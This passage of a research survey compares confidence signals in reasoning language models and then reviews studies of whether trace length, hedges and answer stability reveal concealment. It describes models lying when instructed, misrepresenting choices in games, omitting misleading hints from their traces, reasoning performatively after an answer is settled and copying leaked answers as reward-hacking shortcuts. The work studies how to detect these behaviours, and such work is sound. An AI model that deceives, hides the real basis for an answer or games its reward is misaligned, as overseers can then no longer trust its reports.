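The average decisiveness of a trace can also be a poor guide to accuracy across different kinds of questions. DeepSeek-R1-8B got 76% right on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, and 6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but its traces sounded about equally decisive on both (0.67 and 0.68). The comparison does not show how well wording separates right from wrong answers within either set, where subject and style vary less.

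The internal measures also gave different results for the same traces. On Humanity's Last Exam, QwQ-32B's wording had an average decisiveness of 0.55, while its internal confidence was 0.61 by token probabilities, 0.70 by repeated sampling and 0.82 by hidden states. The wording therefore looks almost faithful when compared with token probabilities but much too hesitant when compared with hidden states, although only 11% of the answers were right.

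## Which signals detect errors best

The signals differ in what a user needs to measure them, what they cost and how they usually fail. The table includes token probabilities, an internal signal, for comparison.

| Signal | What it needs | Extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | One sample, a changed prompt | A few tokens | Almost every answer gets the same high figure |
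| Agreement | Several samples | A full answer per sample | The model repeats one wrong answer |
| Trace length | One sample, a visible trace or token count | None | A new prompt or question set changes how much the model writes |
| Response time | One sample, a clock | None | Server load and settings swamp the signal |
| Hedges in the answer | One sample | None | Most wrong answers contain no hedge |
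| Hedges and self-corrections in the trace | One sample, a visible trace | A word list for each model | Counts follow length, and many checks are routine |
| Stated confidence plus agreement | Two or more samples, a changed prompt | At least one more full answer | The model repeats one wrong answer and rates it highly |
| Token probabilities | One sample, access to the probabilities | None | Close to 1 after long reasoning, right or wrong |

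Agreement between samples takes the most compute to measure, especially for reasoning models. The two Qwen3 models in Althoubi's study averaged 6,324 tokens per answer with reasoning on and 1,405 with it off. At that rate, eight samples with reasoning on use about 50,000 tokens per question.

### Stated confidence against agreement

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares the two signals in three open reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Of the 17 tasks, three were in mathematics, eight in science and related subjects, and six in a group labelled humanities, which includes law and business. Each model answered every question ten times, each time stating its confidence from 1 to 100. The researchers then repeatedly drew smaller sets from these ten samples to estimate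 the results a user would get with fewer samples.

The most common answer counted as final. Stated confidence was the average figure among the samples that gave this answer, and the combined score gave both signals equal weight:

Combined score = ½ × agreement + ½ × average stated confidence

These are the average AUROCs:

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
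| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, stated confidence averaged higher than agreement at every sample count. With eight samples, agreement was ahead on four individual tasks. It led clearly on AIME competition problems and law, and narrowly on physics and engineering.

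Del and colleagues report that combining the signals with only two samples raises AUROC by up to 12 points (0.12) on average. That figure is the gain over a single sample in mathematics, where the exact value is 0.129. The gain was 0.064 in each of the other two groups and about 0.075 over all 17 tasks. Compared with stated confidence from two samples, which takes the same amount of compute, the gain was 0.108 in mathematics and about 0.045 elsewhere. Much of the mathematics gain also comes from AIME, which has only 60 problems. Without AIME, the gain over a single sample falls from 0.129 to 0.079.

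Combining sample agreement with stated confidence is still the most efficient method in the study. With two samples, it beat eight samples of either signal alone on 14 of the 17 tasks. Two samples can only agree or differ, so agreement alone leaves most pairs of questions tied, and stated confidence breaks the ties. As long as the model states more than 50%, any answer on which the samples agree ranks above any answer on which they differ, and stated confidence sorts the answers within each group. For example, the combined score is 0.80 if the samples agree and the model states 60%, but only 0.75 if they differ and the model states 100%. The exact weights hardly mattered unless one signal got almost none.

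Devic and colleagues tested a sum of length and stated confidence, which takes less compute because it needs only one sample. Neither combination addresses errors that the model repeats across samples and also states with high confidence.

Del and colleagues also tried six ways of getting the confidence figure. Three of them used a second pass in which the model read the finished trace. No method was best in all three groups. A second pass that judged confidence from the hedging language in the trace did worst in every group, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.72.

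### Why other studies rank the signals differently

Stated confidence did much worse in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025), which tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small model without reasoning training, on four question sets. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but it got only 65% right. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 on this set, compared with 0.84 for the probability of the generated text. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.70 for stated confidence, 0.79 for similarity among five samples and 0.84 for text probability.

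*The First Token Knows* (2026) reports the same ranking for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answering short factual questions. The model's confidence in the first token of its answer had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for agreement by meaning and 0.70 for stated confidence.

The main difference from the study by Del and colleagues is probably the models. Small models without reasoning training often give nearly the same confidence rating every time. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), only 3% to 13% of numerical ratings fell below the top of the scale, and the AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.68 depend on those few answers. Reasoning makes stated confidence more informative, as Podolak and Verma found when they varied the length of DeepSeek's traces. But reasoning may also weaken agreement. Del and colleagues compared low and high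 reasoning effort in gpt-oss-20b at equal token budgets, and agreement was markedly weaker at high effort in mathematics, physics and psychology. Althoubi compared Qwen3 with reasoning on and off and found a small effect in the same direction.

Token probabilities also depend on whether the model reasons first. When a model answers a factual question directly, it has to choose at the first token of the answer, but after a long trace the choice has usually been made already. Tracking token probabilities through the whole trace can capture uncertainty from before that point. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on how uncertainty changes along a trace in five small models. Uncertainty fell more steeply early in correct traces. The best AUROC was 0.81 on GSM8K, and using only the first 300 tokens gave 0.80. But the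 method needs access to the model's internals and a set of marked answers to train on, and on a set of logic puzzles it was close to chance for two of the five models.

Some of the conflict between studies disappears when the same signals are compared. Althoubi calls agreement the strongest single signal, but the twelve signals in that study did not include stated confidence from 0 to 100. Agreement over eight samples on GPQA Diamond performed similarly in two studies, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.80 in Althoubi's four reasoning setups and an average of 0.75 in the study by Del and colleagues. In the latter study, stated confidence averaged over eight samples reached 0.81, so it might have beaten agreement in Althoubi's study too. Ding compared the two signals directly in GPT-4.1 mini, and agreement had the higher rank correlation with correctness (0.31 against 0.21). That difference could easily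 be chance, because the test used 50 GPQA questions and only 39 had a readable confidence figure.

The choice of score can also reverse the signals' ranking. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions and mathematics. On the 842 questions where they had every signal, stated confidence had about half the calibration error of agreement (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Once rescaled to match accuracy, the stated figures clustered around the average success rate, as Skywork-OR1's confidence phrases did.

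Longer tasks may need different signals. Lin and colleagues followed agents, models that act over many steps, for up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

### The guessing ceiling

Lucky guesses keep any signal from reaching an AUROC of 1 on a multiple-choice test. The limit of about 0.735 that Althoubi calculated for Gemma 3 12B on GPQA Diamond comes from a general formula. It uses the model's accuracy a and the chance rate c to work out the share K of answers that the model knows:

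K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

The ceiling is then:

Highest AUROC = K/a + (1 − K)c / (2a)

The first term covers the right answers that the model knew, and the second covers its lucky guesses, which count half. For Gemma, a = 0.386 and c = 0.25 give K = 0.181, and the two terms are 0.470 and 0.265. The ceiling is higher for more accurate models. Qwen3 32B with reasoning on got 69.5% right on the same test, which gives a ceiling of 0.927. The ceiling also rises with the number of answer options. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten, it was at least 0.98 in all eight setups. The ceiling applies equally to every signal tested on the same answers.

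Misconceptions can raise the ceiling, although Althoubi argues that relaxing the know-or-guess assumption would only lower it, because a model with partial knowledge knows fewer answers outright. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, of which it knows 20, holds a firm misconception about 20 and guesses on 60, getting 15 of those right. Its accuracy is 35%, and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.69. A signal that picked out the 20 known answers but could not tell the rest apart would reach an AUROC of 0.79. Althoubi's finding that wrong answers bunch together suggests that models do not simply guess when they don't know. In practice, a misconception tends to look like knowledge, so real signals may stay below the formula's limit anyway. All 16 AUROCs that Althoubi checked were at least 0.09 below it.

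### Voting with confidence

One use for a confidence signal is to improve majority voting by giving confident samples more weight. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) calculates that a model that is right 60% of the time needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy with a plain vote. It would need fewer than ten if right answers carried twice the weight of wrong ones.

Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight model setups and five question sets (280 combinations), with eight samples per problem. Six methods used one signal each, and the seventh used a formula fitted to all six. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Before correction, only five reached the usual significance threshold, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

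A null result from many small tests is weak evidence by itself, since each test covered at most 500 problems and the two voting methods rarely disagreed. The rate of disagreement is more informative, as weighting made no difference in 98.5% of cases. In the other 1,010 cases, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in the rest of those 1,010, weighting raised overall accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

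A signal can have a high AUROC and still be of little use for voting, because voting compares answers to the same question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested a signal in five reasoning models: the gap between the most likely next token and the twentieth, averaged over the response. Right answers scored higher than wrong answers to different questions 80% of the time, but higher than wrong answers to the same question only 58% of the time. The overall AUROC was 0.80 because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions. The studies of stated confidence and length mostly pool questions in the same way, and Del and colleagues give each question a single score, so their high AUROCs may largely reflect which questions are hard.

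A weighted vote can pick the wrong answer even when the signal that sets the weights ranks the answers to a question perfectly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of five samples, four with the same wrong answer and one with the right answer. If the right answer has a weight of 2 and each wrong one a weight of 1, the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2.

Two studies report gains from weighting votes. Zhou and colleagues drew 256 samples per question and weighted each by its certainty over the last 500 tokens, where the information about a particular answer was strongest. Accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.7%, and four of the five models improved. Althoubi's eight samples would leave less room for such an effect. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), weighting 16 samples by stated confidence improved GPT-4.1 nano's results on eight classification tasks.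 The unweighted vote used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, so the change of prompt could explain part of the improvement.

### Abstaining and asking for help

Althoubi tested only voting. The signals are stronger for comparing different questions, which is what a system does when it decides whether to answer, abstain, or pass a question to a person or another model.

Hobelsberger and colleagues combined text probability with similarity among ten samples and kept only answers that scored above 0.8. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 61% for all 500 answers to 87% for the 264 that remained. Of the 236 answers withheld, 162 were wrong and 74 were right. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 68% to 89%, but only 39% of the answers remained. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a missing one. The score also requires token probabilities and a batch of answers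 to set its scale, so a user asking a single question in a chat window could not reproduce it.

A confidence signal can also save computing time. Zhou and colleagues used certainty over the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many samples each question needed, up to 256. This cut generated tokens by 82% and lowered accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points.

Passing a question to another model helps only if that model is better at answering it. Ding used agreement to decide when to pass questions up through three sizes of GPT-4.1. Althoubi reports that this approach scored 0.36, while always using the middle model scored 0.40. The largest model had no accuracy advantage on those questions.

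### Signals and thresholds that do not transfer

Althoubi's fitted formula also shows that a signal's meaning can depend on whether the model reasons. For Qwen3 8B with reasoning off, the log-probability of the answer tokens had a weight of +0.129, so higher probability counted towards the answer being right. With reasoning on, the weight was −0.176, and it was negative in all four reasoning setups. Althoubi argues that the answer's probability then measures how firmly the reasoning trace has already settled the answer, and that this firmness is a bad sign among answers that are wrong anyway.

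These weights apply when the other five signals stay fixed. Agreement carries much of the same information as the probability, so a negative weight does not mean the probability would point the wrong way if used alone. Althoubi fitted each formula once and gives no margins of error. For Qwen3 32B the weight was negative in both modes (−0.379 with reasoning and −0.080 without), so there is only one case of the reversal within a single model.

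Changing the model family hurt calibration more than ranking. When Althoubi fitted the formula on one family and applied it to another, the AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.86 in five of six cases and fell to 0.73 in the other. But a formula fitted on Gemma 3 had a calibration error of 0.343 on Olmo 3, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo 3. A rule such as "accept anything above 0.8" would let through a very different share of errors in the two families, even though the answers were ranked about as well.

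Recent commercial models show the same problem with thresholds. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) covers six models that attach a probability to the option they choose. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, JEV 1.13 was wrong 1.7% of the time, GPT-6 Luna Decisions 2.7% and Solar Decide 10.8%. Kev 4B had the lowest AUROC of the six (0.78) but was wrong only 3.0% of the time at this cutoff, because it gave a probability that high to only 199 of its 1,273 answers. Anyone using a threshold has to set it on marked answers from the same model to similar questions.

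Althoubi's formula combining six signals was no better than agreement alone on the four question sets not used to fit it (an average change of −0.0003). But Del and colleagues found that adding stated confidence to agreement improved error detection considerably, even with eight samples and without any fitting. Stated confidence may therefore contain information that Althoubi's signals lacked.

### When stated and behavioural confidence disagree

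A model might state low confidence yet give the same answer every time, or state high confidence and keep changing its answer. Ghosh and colleagues counted both kinds of case, measuring behavioural confidence by agreement across ten samples. They rescaled the stated ratings to match accuracy and treated each signal as high if it was above 0.5. Among 831 questions, they found 90 with low stated and high behavioural confidence, and only nine with the reverse. At face value, these models seem far more likely to understate their confidence than to overstate it.

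Ghosh and colleagues warn that the ten-to-one ratio is largely a product of the 0.5 cutoff. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the rescaled stated confidence never rose above 0.5, so none of its answers could count as having high stated confidence. All 90 cases of low stated but high behavioural confidence came from two combinations, and all nine of the reverse came from one. A cutoff can also count a small gap as a disagreement and miss a larger one. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.45 and a behavioural confidence of 0.55 counts as a disagreement, but one with 0.05 and 0.45 does not.

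Using the raw figures would reverse the result. When the models gave a number from 0 to 100, 87% of their replies were 90 or higher. With the same cutoff, nearly every answer would count as having high stated confidence, so most disagreements would look like overstatement.

Without a cutoff, the difference between the two signals averaged −0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.114. The average is not very informative, because rescaling two signals to match the same accuracy pushes their averages together. The standard deviation shows that the signals differed on individual questions, but neither a question's length nor whether it contained digits, a year or several names predicted the size or direction of the difference.

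Stated confidence also varied with how it was requested. Ghosh and colleagues asked small models to give their confidence as a number, to give it as one of five labels, and to choose between answering and passing, where a wrong answer lost two points and a right one gained one. The rank correlation between the numbers and the labels was only 0.13. The number also had almost no relation to the choice to pass (−0.07), and the models passed on 27% of even the answers they rated 90 or higher. In Kumaran's larger models, by contrast, stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness (a positive decision–truth gap). Whether an answer counts as a mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its behaviour can therefore depend on how the experimenter asked.

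## Whether implicit cues reveal concealment

A model's stated confidence can also differ from its behaviour because the model is concealing something. Whether implicit cues can reveal concealment depends on how each cue would look if the model were hiding its evidence.

### Four cases, and a known falsehood

The evidence behind a model's answer can be strong or weak, and the confidence it states can be high or low. The last two columns of this table assume that trace length and answer instability follow the evidence, whatever the model says about it:

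| Evidence | Stated confidence | Case | Expected trace | Expected answers when sampled again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | High | Honest confidence | Short | Stable |
| Weak | Low | Honest doubt | Long | Varied |
| Weak | High | Bluffing | Long | Varied |
| Strong | Low | Feigned doubt | Short | Stable |

Bluffing looks like honest doubt in the last two columns, and feigned doubt looks like honest confidence, so a cue can point to concealment only in combination with the stated confidence. Suppose a model writes about 500 tokens and gives the same answer in all eight samples when it knows something, but writes 3,000 tokens and gives the same answer in only four of eight when it doesn't. A 3,000-token answer that appears in four of eight samples with a stated confidence of 95% fits bluffing. A 500-token answer that appears in all eight with a stated confidence of 40% fits feigned doubt.

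An honest but poorly calibrated model, like the small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, could also produce both patterns, so a mismatch alone does not show concealment.

A cue to uncertainty need not reveal deception, because a model that states a known falsehood is not undecided about the truth. Such an answer fits the table badly. If the model's evidence strongly supports A and it confidently says B, the answer counts as a bluff because its evidence for B is weak. On a question with four options, the model might pick the same false option every time, giving an entropy of zero, which looks like knowledge or a firm misconception. It might also pick at random among the three false options, giving an entropy of ln 3 (about 1.10 nats), which looks like ignorance. The trace could be short because the question is easy, or longer because the model works out the truth and then chooses another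 answer.

### Longer traces before false answers

People tend to respond more slowly when they lie, and one explanation is that a liar has to bring the truth to mind and then suppress it. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, tested whether reasoning models show a similar cost. They told three models to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who speaks without regard for the truth, and gave each role the same 210 multiple-choice questions. This table gives typical trace lengths (geometric means) as multiples of the truth-teller's:

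| Model | Liar | Indifferent to truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.04 | 2.07 |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 3.13 | 4.05 |

The Gemma figures cover only responses in which the model reasoned. It skipped reasoning in 28% of its responses as a truth-teller but only 6% as a liar.

The result for the indifferent role counts against the explanation that prompted the study. Morales and colleagues expected this role to produce the shortest traces, because someone who doesn't care about the truth has no need to work it out. They suggest that the models spent tokens working out what the role required, especially as the prompt also told them to think carefully. The models interpreted the role differently. When playing it, Gemma gave the right answer 12% of the time, Qwen 41% and GPT-OSS 76%. Some of the extra length of the liar's traces may also come from interpreting an odd instruction.

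The questions were also so easy that all three models got at least 99.9% right when answering truthfully, so the experiment compares lies only with confident honest answers. A long trace might reflect either a lie or honest uncertainty about a hard question, and these results can't distinguish the two. The results are also averages over many answers, and Morales and colleagues did not test whether the token count identifies individual lies.

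Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, did not instruct models to lie. Models played two-player games in which each player chose A or B and could send the other a message about their own choice. Some models chose one option and announced the other. All four reasoning models tested produced longer traces when their message misrepresented their choice. This comparison was not part of the planned analysis, and a competitive game may require more reasoning than one with nothing at stake. After controlling for trace length, Taylor and Bergen found only mixed evidence that words such as "trick" or "mislead" were more common in traces that accompanied misleading messages.

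To distinguish lying from difficulty, an experimenter has to compare lies with honest errors. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) does this with an internal signal that measures how much of a model's hidden state falls outside its eight strongest directions. In Phi-3-mini, the signal separated instructed lies from honest errors perfectly, though the test used only 34 lies. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest instruction-tuned model tested, honest errors also raised the signal, so even a measure taken from inside a model can partly conflate deception with uncertainty.

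### Traces that omit the real reason

A model can also conceal why it gave an answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases the model followed the hint to a wrong answer. Young searched the trace and the final answer separately for words related to the hint:

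| Where the hint appears | Share of cases | Median trace length |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% | 4,832 tokens |
| Trace only | 55.4% | 4,276 tokens |
| Neither | 11.8% | 4,348 tokens |

In the remaining 0.5%, it appeared only in the answer. Length barely distinguishes these groups. The reported effect size between the top two rows converts to an AUROC of about 0.53, and a comparison within each model found no significant difference. Morales and colleagues cite an earlier study by Chen and colleagues in which traces that left out the real influence were longer, so the evidence on length conflicts.

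Keyword matching may hide a real difference. Young's lists include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a long trace could easily contain by chance. The matching would then count a trace as acknowledging the hint when it never did.

Omission is also weak evidence of concealment. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in its final answers, but many of those answers were a single letter. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace may leave out an influence because it is incomplete. When the experimenters sampled Gemma 3 4B up to 16 times, its rate of acknowledging a professor's hint rose to nearly 0.9. For two other kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference, so incompleteness does not explain every omission.

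### Reasoning after the answer is settled

If a model has settled on an answer but keeps writing as though undecided, its trace misrepresents its uncertainty. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They cut each trace at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways: by probing the hidden states, by forcing the model to answer at once, and by having another model read the text so far.

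On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the probe and the forced answers often gave the final answer near the start, well before the reader could find it in the text. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, DeepSeek's internal state and its text moved towards the answer together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning that continues after the answer is settled "performative", but their explanation doesn't require any intent to mislead. Training mostly rewards right answers, so it does little to make a model stop writing once it has one.

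Even in this setting, backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations were less common when the probe stayed confident. In DeepSeek's MMLU-Redux responses, they made up 2.0% of steps when the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout, and 4.5% in the other responses. However, they did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence, so a "wait" is better evidence about the whole response than about the point where it appears.

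Models often keep reasoning after they settle on an answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens in five models came after the model first reached its final answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that continuing to reason after committing to an answer was the main mismatch between trace and internal state in nine open-weight models. The 41% to 52% figure may overstate how early models settle, because it counts from the first time a trial answer matches the final one. On a four-option question, a model that is still guessing will match by chance a quarter of the time.

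Two other results suggest that much of the later text is useful. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), the probability of the final answer kept rising until the end of the trace in nearly all the models tested. *VERS* (2026) treats an answer as settled when four checks in a row agree, which took a median of about 540 tokens. Returning that answer immediately lowered accuracy by 13.7 percentage points, so an answer that looks settled may still improve. Ending the reasoning at the same point but letting the model write out its answer lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points.

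### Too little effort as a warning

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, use early answers to detect undisclosed shortcuts. They trained models on problems with deliberate loopholes, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem disguised as an ID number in the prompt. The models learned to copy the number while still writing out plausible working. The method, TRACE, is based on the idea that a model using such a shortcut needs little of its written working to earn its reward.

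TRACE cuts the trace at several points, forces an answer at each one, and measures the average reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the trace used. Here is an invented example:

| Share of trace used | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Copies the answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |

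A response counts as suspicious if it scores above the same model's average from before training. To check the results, Wang and colleagues identified real shortcuts by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one and seeing whether the model then failed.

Detection is measured by an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that used the shortcut with the share of shortcuts that were flagged; 1 is perfect. For a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, TRACE scored close to 1.0 on mathematics, while a much larger model that read the traces scored about 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model below 0.1. When only about a quarter of the training problems contained the leaked answer, TRACE still scored above 0.8 on mathematics. Trace length developed in much the same way in models trained with and without the loophole, so it could not be used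 to detect the shortcut.

The cue here points in the opposite direction from the one in the role-play experiment, where untruthful answers came with more reasoning. The direction depends on what the model conceals, since copying an answer saves work but choosing to give a false one may add some. An honest model can also reach the answer early on an easy question, as DeepSeek did on MMLU-Redux, so a high TRACE score is suspicious only if the problem should have needed the reasoning. TRACE also requires control over the reasoning trace and a way to score each forced answer, so developers can use it but ordinary users can't.

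### Whether deceptive choices are less stable

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that deceptive choices changed more often than honest ones when they sampled a model again or reworded the question. The models faced dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and the user would lose a raise by correcting the mistake. The model recommends honesty or deception but does not deceive anyone itself, so the result is only indirect evidence about concealment.

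Yuan and colleagues take the difference as a sign that deception is fragile, but a general preference for honesty would produce the same pattern. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered without reasoning. If a model had an 80% chance of choosing honesty on every dilemma, a deceptive first answer would change on the next sample 80% of the time and an honest one only 20%, and any other choice it rarely made would look fragile for the same reason. Yuan and colleagues also tracked which way the model leaned from sentence to sentence, and found that it held deceptive positions for shorter stretches even in traces that ended with a deceptive recommendation. This is better evidence, although a general preference for honesty could explain it too.

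Yuan and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the recommendation from traces cut off before the decision. It recognised about 97% of the traces that led to honesty but only 53% of those that led to deception, which they describe as no better than chance. Taken together, the two figures are more encouraging, because a trace labelled deceptive would usually be deceptive. In a balanced set of 200 traces, Gemini would label 56 as deceptive and be right about 53 of them, but it would miss the other 47 deceptive traces.

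### Deceptive wording in an interrogation game

In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can detect a deceptive model in conversation. Visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two GPT-4.1 agents about a fictional incident, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account. One agent had instructions to tell the truth and the other had permission to deceive. Players could ask each agent up to four questions before choosing which one to shut off. Of 467 games started, 415 reached a verdict.

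| Feature of the answers | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 75.1 words | 70.7 words |
| Answers with a hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Average number of question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Players picked the deceptive agent 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier using length, hedges, question marks and ellipses was right 75.6% of the time, and always choosing the agent with fewer words was right 60.8% of the time. Players did worse in games where they accused an agent directly (50.6%) than in games where they didn't (60.2%).

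The deceptive agent knew what had happened in the story, so its extra hedges did not come from missing evidence. They were close to feigned doubt, and a reader who took them as a sign of uncertainty would have been wrong.

The result may not extend to cases where a model deceives without being told to. Candussio and colleagues wrote the role instructions, and the classifier may have learned how those roles sound in three fixed scenarios. The deceptive agent was also free to tell the truth in any given answer, so the table groups answers by role, not by whether they were lies. Answers within a game also depend on one another, so the statistical tests overstate the certainty of the results.

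The classifier's score is close to what researchers achieve when detecting human lies. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect deception from text. Across 3,653 classifiers, the pooled accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were deceptive. Methods based on single verbal cues reached only 55% to 60%. Language models did not raise the accuracy ceiling. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

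An accuracy of 75% is less useful when lies are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 statements are deceptive and a detector correctly classifies 75% of both the deceptive and the honest ones. It flags about 255 statements as deceptive, but only seven or eight of them are. With models, unlike human speakers, an experimenter can put the same question to an identical copy hundreds of times and count every token.

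### The cost of faking every cue

That advantage supports the argument that making stated confidence, trace length, wording and stability all look ordinary at once should be harder for a concealing model than controlling any one of them. Suppose a concealed answer looks ordinary on each of four cues 80% of the time, and the cues are independent. Flagging any answer that looks unusual on at least one cue then catches 59% of concealed answers, compared with 20% when checking a single cue. But if honest answers look ordinary on each cue 95% of the time, false alarms rise from 5% to 19% of honest answers. Real cues also overlap, as hedge counts and trace length do, so adding another often provides little new information.

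A detector also needs a baseline of the same model telling the truth on similar questions, because the relationship between length and concealment varies between settings. Untruthful answers came with longer traces in the role-play experiment and shorter replies in RogueAI, while length was almost no help in detecting omitted hints. Morales and colleagues had a baseline because every model answered every question in all three roles, and the RogueAI classifier could compare each deceptive agent with a truthful copy in the same game.

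Building that baseline outside an experiment requires knowing which of the model's past answers were honest. TRACE takes its threshold from the model before training, assuming that this version used no shortcuts. Wang and colleagues note that if it did use shortcuts, the threshold would be too high and the method would miss more of them. Further training can also change how a model reasons when it is being honest, which would make an old baseline misleading.

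## What training on stated confidence does to the implicit cues

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Anyone who compares the stated figure with the model's behaviour, whether to catch errors or concealment, then needs to know whether that behaviour is still as informative as before. A simple argument suggests that it is:

1. The training reward depends only on the stated figure.
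2. Training therefore mainly changes how the model produces that figure.
3. Trace length, hedges and answer instability are by-products of answering, so they stay as they were.

There are four possible outcomes for each cue:

- It stays unchanged.
- It becomes more informative, separating right answers from wrong ones better than before.
- It becomes less informative.
- It is no longer independent of the stated figure, so it adds little for a user who already knows the figure.

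The fourth outcome can occur together with any of the others. Suppose stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.70 before training, and combining it with trace length raises the AUROC to 0.78. If training raises the AUROC of stated confidence alone to 0.78 and adding length no longer improves it, length has become redundant, even if its own AUROC hasn't changed.

A change in average length does not show which outcome occurred, because doubling every trace's length would leave the AUROC of length unchanged.

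### The calibration reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence as a fraction, then:

Reward = z − (c − z)²

Because z² equals z, this simplifies to 2cz − c². For an answer with a chance p of being right, the average reward is:

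Expected reward = 2cp − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last form shows that the reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70%, but about 0.43 if it states 95% and 0.40 if it states 40%.

The correctness term stops a model from getting a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which the Brier penalty alone would allow. With the term included, that response scores 0, and a calibrated answer with any chance of being right scores higher on average.

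Damani and colleagues prove that other scoring rules also work if their penalties are bounded. The logarithmic score does not, because its penalty has no limit. Under that score, a calibrated answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is about −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn more than an honest attempt, since its reward is 0.

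The first premise of the survival argument therefore holds only in part, because the reward also depends on whether the answer is right. If a model has a 60% chance of being right and states 90%, its expected reward is 0.27. Stating 60% instead would add 0.09, but raising the chance of being right to 70% would add 0.18, even if the model still stated 90%. If longer working or an extra check makes a right answer more likely, training can encourage these behaviours even though the reward doesn't measure them.

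Training can also change the cues by making whole responses more probable. Damani and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several responses to the same question and makes every token more probable in those that score above the group's average. If a response scores well because of its answer and its confidence figure, a "wait" in the middle of its reasoning becomes more probable too.

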